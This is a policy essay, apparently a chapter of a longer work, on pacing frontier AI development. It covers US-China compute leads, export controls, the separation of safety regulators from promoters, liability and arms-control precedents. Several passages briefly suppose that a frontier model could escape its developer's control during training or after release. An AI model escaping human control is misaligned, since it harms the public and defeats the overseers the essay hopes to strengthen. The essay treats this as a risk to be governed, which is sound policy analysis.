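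Under the plan proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, training would continue, but outside evaluators would work inside each frontier developer with access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would help where competition law is an obstacle. Democracies would also seek agreements with authoritarian states while keeping their own lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need", according to a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

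ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind. If each month of American delay shortened the lead by a month, the lead would run out well before the end of Amodei's first year.

ChinaTalk argues that a delay in releasing American models would shrink the American lead by less than the length of the delay, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones. They train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, and copy methods that American developers have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American developers held each new model for an extra six months before release, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the real gap might barely change.

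How much of its lead a country gives up, and how much safety it gains, depends on the kind of delay its government chooses. Holding back releases uses up little of the lead and gives testers more time with each model. But the developer can keep building more capable models and using them internally, so holding back releases does little about the loss of control that worries Amodei. Limiting developers' computing power slows progress and would, according to ChinaTalk, use up a chunk of the lead, though probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a large cut in computing power causes a smaller loss of progress. If every step took ten times as much, a developer that gave up half its computing power would fall back by only about a third of a step.

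Some of the slipstream would remain in either case. Spies can steal a model before its release, and researchers talk.

### Chips and the rule of November 2026

A country can extend its lead by going faster or by slowing its rival. The lead is supposed to give the country time to be cautious, but going faster means being less cautious, so people who want that time prefer to slow the rival. Their main tool is export controls on chips. Frontier developers need huge numbers of advanced chips from a very specific supply chain, which *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes as a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain AI. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei's essay supports limits on sales to China of both chips and the equipment for making them, along with action against model theft and unauthorised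 distillation.

People who think the risks are overstated disagree among themselves about these controls. A country can also try to win by selling its technology everywhere, and Huang long argued that export bans would push Chinese developers towards Chinese chips. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Trump kept the controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China Nvidia's H200. Beijing avoided buying the H200 so that it could develop its own industry.

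Until November 2026 the controls also had a large gap. They covered shipments of chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, had advised that renting out computing power was a service and fell outside its rules.

BIS released a new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its terms. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. TechCrunch calculates that the limit is roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according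 to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a single job between them. The rule also covers chips already installed in a data centre if the centre later starts renting them to such a company.

Most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because BIS thinks smugglers are especially likely to divert chips from those countries. Chips going to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them.

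The rule loosened the controls in one respect by repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system that the Trump administration had never enforced. The repeal removed an export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists this among the changes. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model without repeating the training, so a lead in chips gives less of an advantage if others obtain the weights.

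The new rule could lengthen the American lead, but the government has not said that it would use the extra time for safety. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) gives the rule's aims as national security and the worldwide adoption of American technology ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

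The rule also had more immediate motives. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department was under pressure over reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, and Trump was leaving for China to meet Xi Jinping. The news report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that he often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before such meetings. Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) links his departure to scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to head a company suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China.

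### Whether a leader would spend its lead

A reserve of time does nothing for safety if the rival takes it away or the leader never uses it.

If a lead allows a country to be cautious, as Amodei argues, Chinese officials have the same reason to want one, and only one country can have it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A newspaper's editorial line is only indirect evidence of what officials think, but their policy suggests they share its view. Xi has funded efforts to make every part of the AI supply chain in China, and China can retaliate against chip controls by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

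Defenders of the controls can reply that China can't catch up quickly without enough chips, however much it wants to. This reply is reasonable for the next few years but gets weaker as China gets better at making its own chips.

Amodei's plan also has a difficulty, because he wants both the largest possible lead and, eventually, an agreement with China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's development to get a deal that binds both countries. Washington would then use chip controls to bargain, and would have to be willing to give some of them up.

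The other doubt is whether the leader itself would slow down. A government that has favoured speed at every earlier stage would have to reverse its priorities at the critical point, when the prize seems closest. In the worked example, the government did no testing at *c* = 2. Suppose that near the critical point an accident would do five times as much harm. If the loss from each month of delay is also five times as large, because the winner stands to gain so much more, the total loss is still smallest with no testing. The government would slow down only if its estimate of the danger rose much faster than its estimate of the prize.

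The June shutdown showed that the United States can stop a model. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, cites it as the reason to create intermediate options. But the government did not have to give up any of its lead in the shutdown to make AI safer, since Anthropic could still train new models.

September was closer to a real test, because the United States was ahead and the heads of several leading developers were asking to slow down. Trump refused, saying, "We're leading China in AI," and "I want to keep it that way." One refusal doesn't prove that he or a later president would refuse again after a worse accident, and Trump did not believe that the critical point was near. But the reserve theory depends on the government recognising that point when it comes, and nobody in the administration has said what evidence would show that it had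 come.

Sacks suggests that frightened companies should slow down on their own, which would make a government decision unnecessary. But a company that did so would lose ground to its American competitors as well as to China, so Amodei asks for limits that apply to all of them.

### Safety as a selling point

Governments with little prospect of overtaking the two leading countries often argue that safety rules help an AI industry grow, because people will use AI more if they trust it. The European Union's AI Act (2024) aims to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and its preamble ties this to Europe's ambition to lead the world in such AI. Singapore launched a testing toolkit called AI Verify in 2022 so that companies could show customers that their systems were responsible. The British government treats safety checks as an industry in their own right. In *Assuring a Responsible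 Future for AI* (2024), it estimated that 524 firms in Britain sold them and that the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035.

Chinese Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang made a related argument at Davos in January 2025, comparing AI to a car whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

Amodei hopes for something similar among developers, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic would show that a careful company can succeed, and others would copy it to win customers and staff. In a second essay, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

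Developers already have a commercial reason to provide some kinds of safety. A hospital will pay more for a model that doesn't invent drug doses, and a bank will pay more for one that doesn't leak its customers' records. Governments have little to argue about in these cases. The dispute is over precautions that no customer will pay for. If a model escapes during training, it may harm people who never bought anything from the developer, and a customer who pays extra to prevent this gets no more protection than one who doesn't. Similarly, Walkerton's private laboratory served the client that paid it, not the people who drank the water.

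Amodei's own account suggests that the market doesn't reward every precaution. In the second essay he says Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. thezvi accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but objects that it is racing towards superintelligence to set an example, which encourages others to race too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more pessimistic about a market without rules and calls an open race for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

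Lawsuits can give developers a financial reason to provide some of the missing safety. Sacks points out that a developer whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous claims, which gives it a reason to protect people who are not its customers. But a company can't pay out more than it and its insurers have, so beyond that point a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Regulation can go further by making precautions a condition of sale, as the EU does for the models on its market. Developers then have a commercial reason to take the precautions, but only because a government was willing to impose the cost.

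## The view that a state can settle the conflict within itself

Whether a government will impose such costs depends partly on which of its offices decides. A state can give one office the job of promoting an industry and another the job of regulating it. Its legislature can also make safety a legal requirement, so that officials who want speed cannot trade safety for it. On this view, a state doesn't need an authority above it if it arranges its own offices well.

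The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme works like this on a small scale. The manager of a submarine project is responsible for cost and schedule, while a separate technical authority decides which designs are safe. The manager may choose only among designs that the authority has accepted, regardless of the consequences of a delay.

Governments have tried to do the same for whole industries, usually after a disaster.

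### The Atomic Energy Commission

American nuclear power is the closest precedent for frontier AI, because the government promoted it partly to stay ahead of a rival. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) recounts that in 1953 Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), described a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union and warned that if the Soviets won, countries short of energy would drift towards them. The United States had no pressing need for the electricity, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 still made a private nuclear industry an urgent national goal. Congress told the AEC both to encourage the industry and to protect the public from it.

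A test came in 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The design was much more complex than an ordinary reactor's. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that nobody had enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan the report, and its commissioners voted three to one to let construction begin, provided the utilities settled the safety questions before running the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily allow this, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The reactor started up in the 1960s, and part of its core melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped.

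Walker thinks the commissioners considered promotion more immediate than safety, but not more important. Safety questions were matters of judgement, and they found it easier to assume that scientists would answer them in time than that hesitant companies would build reactors.

Congress considered dividing the AEC soon after the vote. Congressional staff advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit qualified people. By the early 1970s the AEC had lost much of the public's trust through disputes over emergency cooling, radiation limits and waste. Critics compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse. The final push came from the oil embargo of 1973. President Nixon then asked for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors, and presumably license them faster. The separation that safety advocates wanted therefore also served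 the goal of building more reactors.

Congress abolished the AEC in the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, finding it "in the public interest" to separate licensing and regulation from the agency's other work. One new agency took over research, development and weapons, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety. The NRC has five members, no more than three of them from the same party, and the act allows a president to remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Both agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

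Four years later, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) so preoccupied with licensing that it had not given "primary consideration to overall safety issues". It also wrote that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC's practices, which is less surprising given that the act had moved the AEC's regulatory staff into the new agency.

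The separation still seems to have helped. Walker judges that development priorities could override the NRC's safety decisions less easily than they could override the decisions of the AEC's regulatory staff. After the accident the NRC issued no full-power operating licence until August 1980, and it tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning. An agency that had to show the industry was growing would have found that pause harder to defend.

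The NRC's independence has come under pressure since then. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to weigh nuclear power's economic and national security benefits alongside safety. In June he dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, without citing any of the grounds for removal in the act.

### Three later changes

The table compares the AEC with three other regulators.

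| Regulator | Its other goal | What prompted the change | Who ordered it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, US | Build a nuclear industry, and weapons | Lost trust, then the oil embargo of 1973 | Congress, 1974 | Separate safety commission, slow to lose old habits |
| Federal Aviation Administration, US | Promote civil aviation | ValuJet crash, 1996 | Congress, 1996 | Same agency with a new order of priorities |
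| Minerals Management Service, US | Lease the seabed and collect revenue | Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | Interior Secretary, 2010 | Separate bureaus until another secretary merged them in 2026 |
| Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, Japan | Belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power | Fukushima accident, 2011 | Parliament, 2012 | New authority that has refused to let a reactor restart |

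The change in aviation was the smallest. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to make safety the single primary mission of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, which became law that October, included a resulting section titled "Elimination of dual mandate". It made safety the highest priority and removed "promoting" from the FAA's duties, but the agency kept a duty to encourage and develop civil aeronautics. The bill's negotiators explained that they wanted to address a public perception that the FAA's duties conflicted, and didn't intend to change how the agency was organised or what it did.

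The US Minerals Management Service sold offshore drilling leases to oil companies and also inspected their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing 11 workers. Within weeks, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the service broken up, and from 2011 separate bureaus managed leases and enforced safety. Juliette Kayyem, who helped direct the response to the spill, told E&E News (*Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*) that when one body does both jobs, "the push to focus on the licensing starts to overwhelm".

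Like Salazar, his successor Doug Burgum did not need Congress. He recombined the two bureaus by his own order in July 2026 (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The department told the Journal of Petroleum Technology that the merger would improve coordination and leave every safety standard in place. Leading Democrats asked the watchdog that audits federal agencies for Congress to investigate, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jared Huffman. But when the plan first came out in April, some members of Congress appeared not to have heard of it, according to *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (2026), from the same office.

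Japan made the most thorough change. Its nuclear safety agency had belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In June 2012 the Diet, Japan's parliament, voted to replace it with a Nuclear Regulation Authority attached to the environment ministry, and restricted the new body's staff from moving back to the ministries that promote nuclear power. The following month, the Diet's commission on the Fukushima accident called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. The authority applied new standards to old reactors as well as new ones, and operators had to meet them before restarting. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it.

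Even there, the Diet later made a partial concession. In 2023, after energy prices rose, it moved the limit on reactors' working lives from the authority's law to one that the industry ministry administers.

In all four cases, a legislature or minister above the agency made the change and kept both goals. The AEC had asked to be divided in 1973, but only Congress could do it. Congress listed energy self-sufficiency and a stronger position in international trade among the purposes of the 1974 act, along with public health and safety. Dividing an agency stops its officials from quietly trading one goal for the other. The trade-off becomes a dispute between agencies, which is easier to see, but someone higher up still has to settle it.

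### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new, more efficient aircraft from Airbus. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

In September 2020, an inquiry by the House of Representatives' transport committee found that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule. The FAA had let Boeing employees check much of the aircraft on its behalf, and some of them did not pass on concerns they knew about. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency left the aircraft flying while Boeing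 worked on a fix.

All of this happened long after Congress had made safety the FAA's highest priority. The pressure could still reach the agency through the company it relied on for technical knowledge. Congress added to the pressure by pushing the FAA, in a law signed 24 days before the first crash, to delegate more of its work to manufacturers. It then tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020.

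The case is stronger evidence against rewording a statute than against dividing a regulator, because in 1996 Congress changed the FAA's stated priorities but not its staff, its structure or its dependence on Boeing.

### What stands above the agencies

If the head of government and the legislature both want to win the AI race, reorganising the bodies beneath them won't change that. The state then needs something that can hold them to a safety constraint they would rather relax. Courts, a constitution, or an earlier legislature's law that is still in force might do this. Voters can also replace the people in charge, but only at intervals.

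The AEC's 1971 court defeat shows how a law can do this. Congress had passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969, which required every federal agency to consider the environmental effects of its work. The AEC interpreted the act narrowly because it feared that broad reviews would delay new reactors. Environmentalists sued over two reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, and an appeals court ruled that the AEC's interpretation "makes a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, the new chairman, and his fellow commissioners decided not to appeal. According to Walker, Schlesinger told the industry that the AEC would no longer fight its political and commercial battles.

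The AEC changed without an accident forcing it to, but the plaintiffs needed a law that already stated the duty, a right to sue, and judges independent of the agency. No U.S. federal law imposes a comparable duty to keep frontier AI under human control, so a court would have nothing to enforce. Courts can also loosen a constraint over time, as the Supreme Court did in 2025 when it told judges to defer substantially to agencies in cases under the same environmental act.

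A constitution can bind the legislature as well. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden to future generations, and the legislature tightened the law within months. But legislators can also loosen a constitutional limit when it gets in the way of competing with a rival. Germany's constitution restricts government borrowing, and in March 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine and American support in doubt, two-thirds majorities in both chambers exempted most defence spending from the limit. They may well have been right. A government that believed it was losing an AI race could make the same argument for relaxing a limit on AI.

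China has no court that can overrule the Communist Party's leaders, but those leaders can still divide a ministry. Until 2013, the Ministry of Railways both ran the trains and regulated their safety. That year, two years after a collision near Wenzhou killed 40 people, the government gave the trains to a state company and safety regulation to a new administration. Debt and corruption in the ministry were also reasons for the change. The leaders could reverse such a decision, and nobody outside the party could stop them.

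### Where the AI bodies sit

Most of the bodies that test or regulate frontier AI belong to a department that also promotes it.

| Body | Where it sits | Its safety work | What it or its parent promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US | Commerce Department | Tests models that developers share | American industry and leadership in AI standards |
| AI Security Institute, UK | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests models and does research, without legal powers | Economic growth through AI |
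| AI Office, EU | European Commission | Enforces the rules for general-purpose models | Use of AI and a stronger European AI industry |
| Cyberspace Administration, China | Under a party commission headed by Xi Jinping | Assesses and registers AI services | Development and security, with equal emphasis |

CAISI is in much the same position as Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, dropping "Safety", he also told it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The office that could warn the government about an American model therefore also defends American models abroad. CAISI cannot block a release, so a conflict between these tasks is most likely to affect what it reports and how firmly.

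Britain's AI Security Institute also answers to a minister responsible for growth. It depends on developers for access, and a critical report could make them less cooperative.

The EU comes closest to applying the lessons of the precedents, even though its AI Office both enforces the rules and promotes AI. The AI Act sets out the duties of frontier developers, the Commission can fine companies that break them, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the Commission's decisions. Weakening the duties requires a new law approved by both the European Parliament and the member states. That requirement protects the duties only to a degree, since both approved a delay to some other AI rules in 2026.

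Moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department would remove the most obvious conflict. For it to match the NRC, Congress would also have to give it commissioners with fixed terms, a duty limited to safety, and the power to stop a release. The agency would still need a budget from Congress and a president willing to leave it alone.

### State laws in the United States

The American constitution provides another way to divide the two goals, because states can regulate where the federal government does not. Governors do not have to equip an army or outpace a foreign rival, so the race with China should matter less to them.

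California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The act also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither law gives officials the power to approve a model before its release. The laws mainly provide information about developers' risks and safety incidents, some of which replaces what the federal government lost when Trump repealed its reporting requirements for developers.

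States have their own competitiveness goals, however. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size instead of how risky their use was, but he also warned against curtailing innovation and pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Companies can move to another state more easily than to another country, so a state may worry more than the federal government about driving them away.

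The federal government can also override state laws, as Trump has been trying to do with state AI laws. The history of nuclear power suggests states can have some influence even when they are overruled. In 1969 Minnesota limited a new plant's radioactive releases to about 3 per cent of what the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) allowed. Federal courts ruled that only the AEC could regulate radiation. But the dispute helped draw public attention to the AEC's radiation limits, and in June 1971 the AEC proposed cutting permitted releases by a factor of about a hundred. Walker describes the proposal as partly an attempt to reassure the public.

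States later found a way to stop a plant from operating. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required an evacuation plan for the area around each reactor and expected states to help write it. New York refused to help with the plan for Shoreham, a finished plant on Long Island, and the plant's owner eventually agreed never to run it. Massachusetts tried the same against Seabrook, just over its border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC decided that it could accept a plan written by the utility alone, reasoning that officials would help in a real emergency, and Seabrook got its licence. A state thus had influence only when its cooperation was necessary. Frontier developers need electricity and land from states, but they can get these in many places.

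### Ball's case against a central regulator

Some people who want frontier AI governed think a new national regulator would do it badly. Ball (2025) makes the fullest case for this view in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Ball, who later helped write the White House's AI Action Plan, accepts that frontier models pose serious risks and that developers are best placed to reduce them, but he doubts that a single government agency can make them do so.

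One reason is regulatory capture. Developers know far more about their models than any official, so officials will tend to defer to them. Ball worries more about capture by other groups that stand to lose work to AI, such as doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies. A general regulator would give them a single place to lobby for rules that slow AI down, and he thinks elected legislatures should settle those disputes in the open. He also expects an agency to adopt new technology too slowly, to struggle for money, and to have trouble persuading companies to share their secrets. His example of underfunding is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the chip controls with outdated computer systems even though both parties support its work.

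Ball would have the government license several private bodies to oversee developers. Developers could choose whether to join one. A developer that met its body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. The bodies would compete, and the government would watch for any that attracted developers by being lax.

This plan would help a government with conflicting goals, because the people checking the models would not work for an office that wants to win a race. But the government would still decide which bodies to license and how lenient was too lenient, so the conflict could affect those decisions. Developers would also choose their own overseer, and they have a reason to prefer a lenient one. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants developers' decisions oriented towards the public interest, and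 competition among overseers for developers' business would not ensure that.

The AEC's history also complicates Ball's argument about capture. In the 1950s the industry was hesitant, and Congress and the AEC pushed it to go faster. A government that wants to win a race may be lenient without any lobbying, and protections against capture by companies do little to prevent that.

A narrow mandate can address the worry about other interest groups. The AEC could regulate only radiation, and in the 1960s it refused to control the hot water its licensed plants discharged into rivers. Courts upheld the refusal, although critics accused the AEC of ignoring a real harm. An AI regulator whose powers covered only catastrophic risks could similarly turn away a lawyers' association that wanted protection from chatbots.

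Recruitment may also be less of a problem than it was in 1956. Ball concedes that the American and British AI institutes have, by most accounts, hired capable experts.

### Lawsuits and the Price-Anderson Act

Ball's system would attract developers by protecting them from lawsuits, but the threat of lawsuits is itself a control on them. Courts can hold developers liable without anyone in government first deciding that safety matters more than speed. The threat of liability made the early nuclear industry hesitate. Private insurers would cover no more than $60 million per reactor, and in 1957 a General Electric manager told Congress that the company would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government covered more.

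Congress responded that August with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of public cover to the private insurance and limited the industry's liability to the total. Walker calls the act "largely promotional in motivation", although it also guaranteed some money for victims. Insurers and engineers had shown the government that nobody knew how bad an accident could be, but Congress removed the financial risk from the companies so that they would build anyway. Ontario's government similarly protected its ministers from lawsuits before Walkerton.

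Ball's exchange is more careful than this, because developers would have to meet a standard to receive protection, which would cover only misuse by customers. A developer would still be liable if its own model escaped. Even so, the more a government fears falling behind, the more tempted it will be to lower the standard and keep the protection.

Europe has moved in both directions on AI liability. In February 2025 the European Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. A separate law, which applies from December 2026, treats software as a product and so holds its makers liable for defects.

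### Examiners inside the companies

A regulator that stations its own staff at a company can rely less on what the company tells it. After Three Mile Island, the NRC placed at least two inspectors at every nuclear site. American bank supervisors work inside the largest banks.

*The Frontier Scenario*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, imagines the same for AI. It follows a fictional developer, Unicorn AI, where a team of 10 to 12 federal examiners works permanently. The examiners can see the company's test results, and they know its habits well enough to notice when an evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two. A separate federal team tests each new model before the company uses it internally, and again before release. The team has 30 days for the first test unless it can show cause for more. Training itself requires no license, so a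 model that became dangerous during training could do harm before the testers saw it.

Permanent examiners would improve the government's process model, which is weak now because CAISI sees only what developers choose to share. But they might also come to sympathise with the people they work beside, and they couldn't make their superiors act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had been slow to force the bank to fix its problems, partly because a policy change by their superiors had encouraged them to be less assertive.

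The fictional system partly guards against this by leaving less to the examiners' discretion. Unicorn has to publish in advance the level of hacking ability at which it will add safeguards. When federal testers find a model has crossed that level, the company stops using it internally until it has dealt with the problem, and no official has to argue in Washington that safety is worth the delay. The regulator still sets the minimum standards for the company's published limits, so a government in a hurry could lower those standards before the next model arrives.

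## The view that rival states can restrain each other by agreement

A government is most tempted to lower its safety standards when it thinks a rival is about to overtake it. Some people therefore want rival states to agree on a limit. They argue that a government wants to win mainly because it fears losing, so if both states accept the same limit, each can keep to it without falling behind. They would not need a higher authority to enforce the limit, because each would have its own reason to comply.

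American officials often describe the race in terms that fit this argument. In June 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who has negotiated with Chinese officials over AI, called China getting ahead the biggest risk America faced on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him saying in September that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter". A limit that bound China equally would remove most of that fear. But governments also compete for the revenue, weapons and influence that AI may bring, and the White House's AI Action Plan aims for dominance, not just parity.

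The worked example on testing shows how much an agreement could change. Suppose *c*, the harm done by each month of delay, is 1, of which 0.7 is ground lost to the rival and 0.3 comes from sales and useful products arriving later. A government acting alone does best to test for three months. If both governments test for the same length of time, neither loses ground to the other, so *c* falls to 0.3 for each and the best choice becomes six months. The accident risk halves, from 5 per cent to 2.5, without anyone ordering either government to test for longer.

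To achieve this, each side's pledge must be conditional on the other keeping its own. If the rival were going to test for six months regardless, the government could test for three and gain three months on its rival, worth 2.1 units. Its total harm would be 3.8 units instead of 4.3, so it would be better off breaking the agreement. But if the rival responded by cutting its own testing to three months, the gain would disappear and the total would rise to 5.9. Each side must also be able to find out soon enough when the other has stopped keeping its pledge.

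### Four kinds of agreement

Rivals can agree on much less than a general slowdown.

| Form | Example for frontier AI | What each government gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional pledge | No training run above a stated size while the rival keeps to the same limit | Speed, for as long as the pledge lasts |
| Narrow ban | No AI system may launch a nuclear weapon | One use of AI |
| Matched testing standards | The same tests, for at least as long, before any release | Some time on each model |
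| Incident warnings | A message to the other capital when a model escapes | Secrecy about its own failures |

A government can make a conditional pledge in a speech, without a treaty or a vote, and can drop it just as easily. A narrow ban is easiest to agree on when neither side much wants what it bans, so it may do little to slow the race. Incident warnings don't slow either side, but they can be awkward to give, because a government that reports an escaped model admits that its controls failed and may reveal what its best models can do.

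### Nuclear tests and missile defences

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried a conditional pledge in the autumn of 1958. All three stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty, and the pause lasted almost three years. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large series of tests, and the United States resumed its own two weeks later.

In June 1963 President Kennedy offered not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty, still in force, that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout, but it left out underground tests because they were harder to detect, and both superpowers kept competing by testing new warheads underground for nearly three decades.

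The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 went further, because it limited weapons that both countries had already begun to deploy. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for limits on missile defences in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, could not see what was wrong with defending one's own people. McNamara answered that each country would respond to the other's interceptors by building more missiles, so both would spend more without becoming safer. The Soviet leaders came to accept this argument over the next five years. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

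Neither country gave up much, since the interceptors of the time worked poorly. The United States shut down its only interceptor site in 1976, within months of completing it. Each country could count the other's launchers by satellite and raise suspected breaches in a standing commission. The United States complained about one Soviet breach for years but stayed in the treaty. In 1983 it detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials denied the breach until 1989, when they admitted it and agreed to take the radar down.

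In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed either country to withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. He wanted defences against missiles from terrorists and from hostile smaller states, none of which the treaty bound. By then interceptors had improved and Russia was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been, so the treaty's limit on defences held the United States back more than before while protecting it from a smaller threat. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia renounced START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

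The treaty lasted thirty years with no higher authority to enforce it, which is good evidence that rival states can restrain each other. But nobody could make either government stay, and the treaty ended when one of them decided, partly because of countries outside the agreement, that the limit no longer served it. A limit on frontier AI would be harder to keep in at least one respect, because AI developers would be holding back a product that already earns them a great deal of money, whereas the superpowers gave up a defence that barely worked.

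### Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a new round of talks on AI safety, but they had announced few details by July, as Chow notes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Anthropic's release of Mythos in April had raised concern in both countries. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) thought the summit had helped put AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for discussion between the two.

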